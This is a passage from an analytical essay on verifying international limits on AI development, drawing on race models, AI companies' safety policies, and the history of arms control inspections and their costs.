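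In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a model in which the best score always wins. They find that whether openness helps depends on "decisiveness", which is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If research is unpredictable, a state that sees a close rival gains little by cutting corners, so both states can be careful. Both cut corners if a small lead almost settles the race.

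In the plotted case, hostility is 0.9 and capability ranges from 0 to 1.44. Knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below 6, knowing both is safer. Knowing neither side's capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but no government can choose to be that ignorant.

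Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the American and British governments to expect success, and spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. If AI follows the same course, sharing information about capabilities will be safest early in an agreement and riskier once both governments think they are close to succeeding.

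The size of the gap has a less consistent effect. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces risk between states with low hostility but increases it between bitter enemies. Roussel and colleagues note that certainty about what it takes to win might encourage a confident leader to race.

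None of this is a strong argument against monitoring a pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the teams can't stop, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. Inspectors who verify a pause can tell a state that its rival isn't racing, which is much more useful. The warning applies better to pacing, under which both states continue to advance, and to the weeks after an agreement breaks down. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting whether a state is within its limits but not how capable its best model is.

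### The argument that speed would bring clarity

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a slow race may be more dangerous than a fast one. She thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development that rivals could observe would shorten the period before AGI. AGI might then help governments foresee how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a sanction, and so avoid wars neither side wanted.

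Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because an open state may lose out to a secretive rival, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also considers that development might produce a patchwork of secret, unreliable systems, and answers that acceleration should come with structured transparency, such as tracking compute and auditing hardware.

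This argument depends mostly on transparency, which states could have without speed. A monitored pause would also let each side see where the other stood. Kreps largely leaves out that speed gives a government less time to check an alarming report before it must respond. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that the pace of competition is itself the danger. He points out that companies used to hold finished models back for months, whereas outside testers now typically get days or weeks. Some of that change reflects better testing procedures, but he attributes part of it to competition.

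Kreps identifies a real weakness of a long pause. If monitoring is poor, each government has many years to imagine what the other is hiding.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959. A special intelligence estimate in December 1957 was a little less alarming. Analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after fielding its first ten, and 500 one or two years after that.

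In 1961 the Soviet Union actually had four, and the United States had 40.

The fear had already led the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, to recommend about $44 billion of extra spending over five years in November 1957. That was roughly a year's defence spending at the time, and about half was for fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of it. American spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet force, but he couldn't publish that evidence without revealing the flights, so the public argument about the gap continued into the 1960 election.

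The United States kept building missiles after learning that it was ahead. American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 missiles in September 1961, yet according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. So at least 960 of them, or about 96 percent, came after the correction, and fear of a gap can't be the whole explanation for these. The armed forces wanted them, Congress supported them, and planners wanted a force that could survive a surprise attack. But the scare helped to build political support and production lines that outlasted it. A state that assembled data centres and research teams after a false alarm about AI might find them equally hard to disband.

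Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if Soviet leaders had backed their claims with evidence. They had none, because the claims were false. Inspectors would have exposed the bluff, so Khrushchev had a good reason to keep them out. A state that is behind in AI might likewise refuse monitoring to hide its weakness, and its rival might take the refusal as a sign of strength.

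No treaty limited missiles at the time, so this was not strictly diversion. But it shows that a government can overestimate a rival by a factor of more than 100, even when it is looking for large rockets on launch pads.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and possession of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly expanded the country's weapons research.

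Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in his memoir *Biohazard*. He estimated that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff at its height and that the whole programme had about 60,000. Some of the work took place in closed cities that most maps didn't show. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Emery-Xu and colleagues estimate that it killed more than 100 people, while other estimates are nearer 70. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

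Evidence suggests that fear played a part. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought the United States had renounced biological weapons as a trick to hide a continuing programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists also cited the possibility of the United States catching up as a reason to put performance before safety. The United States may have contributed to the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, found that double agents had passed Moscow false hints of a secret American biological programme. Alibek changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding them disused.

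His account is good evidence of what people inside the programme believed, but weaker evidence of why the leadership approved it. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and a story about American cheating would have been convenient for motivating scientists. The programme also employed tens of thousands of people, far more than a cautious government would need as insurance. Mutual inspections in the 1970s might have reassured a fearful leadership, but one that wanted the weapons regardless would have refused or obstructed them. The programme would have looked much the same from outside in either case.

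The American response counts against any simple version of the diversion argument. The United States publicly raised the suspicion of a violation in 1980, after reports of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but did not restart its own offensive programme. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little to fear from being the only one without biological weapons. In the worked example, raising the payoff for being the only side to comply from 0 to 1.9 lowers how confident a state must be in its rival's compliance, from 67 to 9 percent, before it will comply itself. Governments that expect AI to be decisive would have more to fear from being the only side to comply.

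### How AI companies treat their competitors' conduct

Brundage observed in September 2025 that the safety policies of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already allowed each company to relax its safeguards if rivals did.

Anthropic has since changed its policy the most. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, apart from the exception that Brundage describes. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but notes that the company had not lowered any existing protections.

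The current text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version on Anthropic's policy page (2026) on 2 December. It explains the change as a collective action problem: if one developer stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The promises about competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

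| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
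| A competitor is close and has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger in the case in the last row, where a delay would also harm the company most and, by Anthropic's reasoning, achieve least. The policy is coherent for a company that can't enforce anything on its competitors, but it wouldn't reliably slow the company down in a close race.

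OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its own safeguard requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was looser in its framework of February 2025, saying that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

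OpenAI is now rewriting its framework. In August 2026 it disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring increases its compute use by about 20 percent. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, as in Gan's model, a company with this overhead on all its research would fall behind a competitor without it by about five weeks a year.

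Companies sometimes hold back alone. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A company can still train better models for its own use during such a pause, so competitors can't tell from the pause whether they are falling behind. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly short. If six more generations of models separated today's AI from superintelligence, the waiting periods would delay superintelligence by at most 12 weeks.

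Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the opposite pressure is "very real". States have no comparable market for recruits or customers, so this mechanism would do much less to support a treaty.

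Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its commitments to delay generally apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about competitors, so it has no obligation to stop when the evidence is poor. A treaty could set the opposite default and require each state to keep complying until it had published evidence of a violation. OpenAI's 2025 conditions are closer to that model, since the company had to confirm the change and announce its response before relaxing anything. But a state that followed such a rule would lose some of its time to respond while it gathered proof, and the less time it had, the more tempted it would be to divert resources while it waited.

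## What past arms control cost and how well it held

States have limited weapons by treaty for more than a century. If the pessimistic argument about AI holds for arms control in general, we would expect some states to have abandoned a treaty because inspection cost too much, or to have cheated because nobody would pay for enough inspection.

### Warships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no cruiser 10,000. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships. Governments told each other the size of their new ships but had no right to board and measure each other's, so checking cost little beyond ordinary naval intelligence.

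Scholars regard the Washington treaty as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems, according to *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia both exceeded their announced size by about 20 percent. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, although the United States relied on a clause allowing extra protection against air and submarine attack. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to the ones they knew about. British officers discovered Gorizia's excess weight only in 1936, when the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs nearly five years after entering service.

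(Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship Yamato, which weighed almost twice what Japan had announced. But Japan began building it in 1937, after the limits had lapsed.)

The naval treaties ended through Japan's open withdrawal, not secret cheating. Japan gave notice in December 1934 because it would no longer accept a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and the limits lapsed two years later.

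### The INF Treaty

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty made on-site inspection a routine part of arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) describes the inspections. American inspectors first checked the Soviet declarations against what they found at 133 bases, within 60 days. Each side could then make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. Rotating teams of about 30 Americans also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant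 in Utah. The Votkinsk factory was still allowed to build a different missile, the SS-25, whose casing was large enough to hide a banned SS-20. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray scanner there that cost about $40 million, while the Soviet inspectors in Utah relied on visual inspection.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had begun flight tests of a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. Russia's interests had changed by then, and President Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries could build such missiles while Russia could not. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and in 2017 it said that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because China, which had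 never joined, had built a large force of such missiles.

Neither side gained a decisive advantage in the decade or so between the first tests and the American withdrawal, because each still had enough long-range nuclear weapons to destroy the other. In Gan's main example, a state that took a decade to respond to secret AI development would have lost its lead about nine years before it responded.

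### From START to the end of New START

The START treaties limited the long-range weapons themselves. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the first year each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications. For example, the United States had to notify Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours.

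Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits. American officials, relying on satellites and other intelligence instead of inspectors, thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

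New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States never formally replied. It objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November but agreed only to hold a dialogue. No negotiations on a successor have begun, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control.

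Either country could now expand its deployed force fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add warheads to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. Even that would probably not let either side disarm the other, so a government that discovered the expansion late would still have time to respond. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, the United States has considered a nuclear treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them, even if small or harmless ones went unnoticed.

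### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons worldwide. Inspectors from the OPCW, which implements the treaty, visit chemical plants that could make weapons and watch members destroy their stockpiles. By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not declared everything. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents tried to kill a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017.

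In both cases other governments learned of the violation because someone had used the weapons. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over Salisbury. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018, but the convention's members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

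### Nuclear safeguards in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all but five of the members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert material from civilian nuclear sites.

Iraq kept its declared sites in order and built a nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. The IAEA routinely cleared Iraq. Krass (1996) recounts in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* that the programme ran for more than ten years without the agency detecting it. American intelligence had suspicions, but the programme's size surprised everyone when inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

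North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't admit inspectors until 1992. Almost at once, they found that their plutonium samples didn't match its declaration, and it refused to let them visit two waste sites that might have explained the difference. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty, and in 2006 tested a bomb, 14 years after the first evidence of a false declaration.

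Iran hid an enrichment plant that an opposition group exposed in 2002. In a 2015 deal, it accepted tight limits on enrichment and unusually close monitoring, which the IAEA expected to cost €9.2 million a year. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States still left the deal and reimposed sanctions in 2018, complaining that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

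### What inspection cost

Inspection cost little compared with military spending. The table shows American costs for four agreements, including a 1990 treaty that limited tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe. The figures come from different years, and I have not adjusted them for inflation.

| Agreement | Yearly cost to the United States | Military spending for comparison |
|---|---|---|
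| INF Treaty, monitoring over 13 years | $38 million | $219 million to $240 million saved in each of the first two years |
| Conventional forces in Europe, first three years | $45 million | $10 billion to $14 billion a year saved by bringing troops home |
| START I, recurring costs (forecast) | $50 million to $100 million | About $9 billion a year saved |
| New START, first ten years (forecast) | $88 million to $117 million | About $95 billion a year for nuclear forces, 2025 to 2034 |

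The first three rows use figures that Krass collected from official and government-funded studies. Some of the savings would have come without a treaty, because the Cold War was ending. The New START figure is a tentative Defense Department estimate reported in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012). The spending figure is a Congressional Budget Office projection discussed in Kimball's *Curb the Skyrocketing Cost of U.S. Nuclear Modernization* (2025). By these figures, New START cost about 0.1 percent as much as the forces it limited. Those forces cost less when the treaty began, but even if they had cost only a third as much, the share would have been below 0.4 percent.

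Inspections account for only part of the cost of arms control. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation* found that the 2012 budget included just over $8 million for the teams that carried out and escorted New START inspections. An arms race could cost far more. The Washington Times (2020) reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that returning to START I force levels would cost the United States between $88 billion and $439 billion. The low end is about 75 times the highest estimate of New START's cost over ten years, although the United States could also let the treaty lapse and spend nothing extra.

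Officials tended to overestimate the cost of inspections. The Congressional Budget Office expected monitoring at the Utah and Votkinsk factories to cost $30 million to $50 million a year, but Krass reports an actual average of $12.4 million. This permanent presence still cost about ten times as much as a year's short-notice inspections, which cost roughly $60,000 each. Proposals to station inspectors inside AI companies would require a permanent presence at every important site.

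Hosting inspectors generally cost more than sending them, because the host had to protect its secrets. The United States reportedly spent about $100 million on secure communications around the Utah plant, which was eight times the yearly cost of monitoring both plants.

The largest expense may have been satellites and electronic intelligence. Krass calculates that if arms control accounted for a tenth of the budgets of the main American agencies involved, that tenth would come to about $1 billion a year, roughly what the United States spent on all the cooperative measures in its arms treaties. Governments treated satellites as free for arms control because they would have bought them anyway to watch their rivals.

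States have also paid for accuracy they didn't need. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States refused to ratify it until 1990, after the Soviet Union had agreed to let Americans measure large explosions on site. For a test at the limit, the new method would have narrowed the range of estimates from 100–225 kilotons to 115–195. The Congressional Budget Office expected the method to cost $50 million to $100 million a year. Krass could find no military advantage the Soviet Union might have gained from the wider range. Both countries soon stopped testing, so the method was hardly needed.

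### Whether the expense made anyone cheat

None of the violators described here seems to have cheated because inspections cost too much. Iraq and North Korea wanted nuclear weapons, and Japan wanted a larger navy. Russia wanted a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and it later suspended New START over Ukraine. It is unlikely that any of them hid a financial motive behind a political one, because the sums were so small.

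Tight budgets did weaken some monitoring. The IAEA's safeguards budget stayed at about $70 million a year, adjusted for inflation, from 1984 to the mid-1990s, while the amount of nuclear material it had to monitor kept growing. Between 1990 and 1994, its inspectors' working days fell by about 14 percent, and the share of sites where they fully met their goals fell from 83 to 68 percent. The agency also spent at least 85 percent of the budget in countries that almost nobody suspected, because it had to treat members equally and most nuclear material was in places like Germany and Japan. Krass thought most people would trade ten years of routine checks in Canada for one day at North Korea's two waste sites. An AI inspectorate that divided its time according to the number of declared chips could make the same mistake.

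Cost also influenced New START. Its negotiators dropped the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and reduced the yearly inspections from 28 to 18. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, complains that the United States gave up strong checks for minor savings and military convenience. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that ten of the 18 inspections each did the work of two earlier ones, and that they had to cover 35 sites instead of 70, so by that count each site received twice as much inspection as before. This reply doesn't address the loss of monitoring at Votkinsk, where inspectors could count new missiles as they left the factory.

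The harm from revealing secrets mattered much more than the expense, mostly because it prevented agreements. For decades the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection as espionage. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the hardest to detect from abroad. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. It supports the pessimists' view that monitoring can make a state refuse an agreement, but gives less support to their view that a state would sign and then race.

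Past arms control agreements suffered more from weak responses to violations than from failures to detect them. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar only in September 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations, and publicly admitted the violation the next month. The Congressional Budget Office concluded from this and similar cases that detecting a violation doesn't guarantee that it can be stopped, as Iklé had warned in 1961. North Korea is the clearest example, because inspectors detected its cheating and other governments still failed to prevent it from building a bomb.

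### Whether states only keep easy promises

States have mostly kept their arms control promises, but this may only mean they promised little. Some scholars of international law, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, observe that states usually comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars blame most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommend consultation, technical help and openness instead of penalties.

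Downs and colleagues object that states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They argue that a treaty should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the reward for cheating grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Even a threat to end the deal permanently can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

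Early nuclear agreements fit this argument. The first, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The next, signed in 1979, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. New START also became easier to keep over time, because both countries planned their new weapons around its limits. States cheated more on the naval treaties, which demanded more of them.

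The INF Treaty and START I are the best evidence that treaties making deep cuts can hold for years without formal penalties. START I cut warheads by about 40 percent. Defenders of the managerial school also point out that a high chance of discovery makes cheating less attractive even if no one punishes it, because a state that expects to lose the benefit has less reason to try. Downs and colleagues accept that these treaties look deep but doubt that they were, because the Soviet government that had built the weapons was disappearing and its successor might have cut them anyway.

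That doubt is stronger for START I than for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before collapsing. But Krass agrees that neither side had much military reason to cheat on the INF Treaty in the late 1980s. Krass thinks the inspections mattered mainly because they showed that the Soviet government wanted to cooperate, and because they brought together soldiers and officials who had long feared each other. If so, the inspections helped make cooperation safe in a trust dilemma, and they would have done less against a government determined to cheat. Russia's later violation fits this reading, because when its interests changed, nothing in the treaty penalized cheating heavily enough to prevent it.

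A pause in AI development would be a very deep agreement, because it would stop work that both governments want to continue. The good compliance record of shallower treaties is poor evidence that the two governments would keep to a pause. Several years of compliance with a pacing agreement would also prove little if they had never intended to reach its limits.

### What carries over to AI

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, states could verify limits on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. The main difficulties would then, in Baker's view, be no worse than ones that states managed in nuclear arms control.

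Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind: the checks under the INF and START treaties, the IAEA's reformed safeguards, and the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. This is encouraging, but states are known to have attempted only a few serious violations under these systems, and any that went undiscovered wouldn't be counted. If there were three attempts, a system that caught only 37 percent of violations would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all three.

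Of the methods used to verify past arms control agreements, counting carries over best to AI chips. Nuclear inspectors compare declarations with what they find, check random samples, read serial numbers, and put seals and cameras on stored material. They could do all of this with chips. Declarations are useful even when they are false, because a government has to keep a detailed lie consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Deliveries had also stopped at Syria's request after the destruction of a building that the agency later concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

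Chips are harder to find than uranium and plutonium, which are rare and radioactive. Trained models, which states would most want to control, are even harder to find. Destroying a missile eliminates it, but anyone who kept a copy of a model could run it on other chips. Better methods also let the same chips produce more capable AI each year, whereas a stored missile's range doesn't change.

Nuclear weapons are slow to produce, which gave inspectors an advantage that doesn't carry over well to AI. The old IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites, yet Baker finds that every programme behind them either became known or ended before it produced a weapon. Iraq had worked for more than ten years without finishing a bomb. Making the nuclear material is the hardest step and takes years of work in large plants, so monitoring could fail for a long time and still leave governments time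 to act. AI inspectors would have a comparable margin only if a secret programme had very few chips and little access to other people's research.

Civilian use complicates control of both nuclear technology and AI. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations, for example, can also enrich it for bombs. The nuclear precedent is still fairly reassuring about the cost. At the end of 1994, the IAEA was responsible for 858 reactors, plants and other locations on a budget of $70 million, or about $82,000 each. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, including the disruption from inspections. The total would stay near the nuclear level only if engineers could develop affordable chips whose computations inspectors can verify without seeing the owner's secrets. Until such chips exist, data-centre inspectors will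 have no test as informative as sampling uranium.

The last difference is that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. American officials proposed international inspections in 1946, but Soviet and American inspectors didn't begin visiting each other's missile bases until 1988. Every strong nuclear verification system in Baker's study grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared nuclear sites. It gained much wider powers to look for undeclared sites only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. The superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before allowing them for the more important long-range ones.

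Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI, with legal powers and methods that states can expand quickly once they have the political will. A few declared data centres and some practice inspections would let governments learn what inspection costs and which secrets it exposes while the stakes are still fairly low, though they would not stop a determined cheater. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 created much of the political will for nuclear arms control, and the serious treaties followed over the next three decades. Governments that waited for a similar scare from AI might have only months to build the system afterwards.
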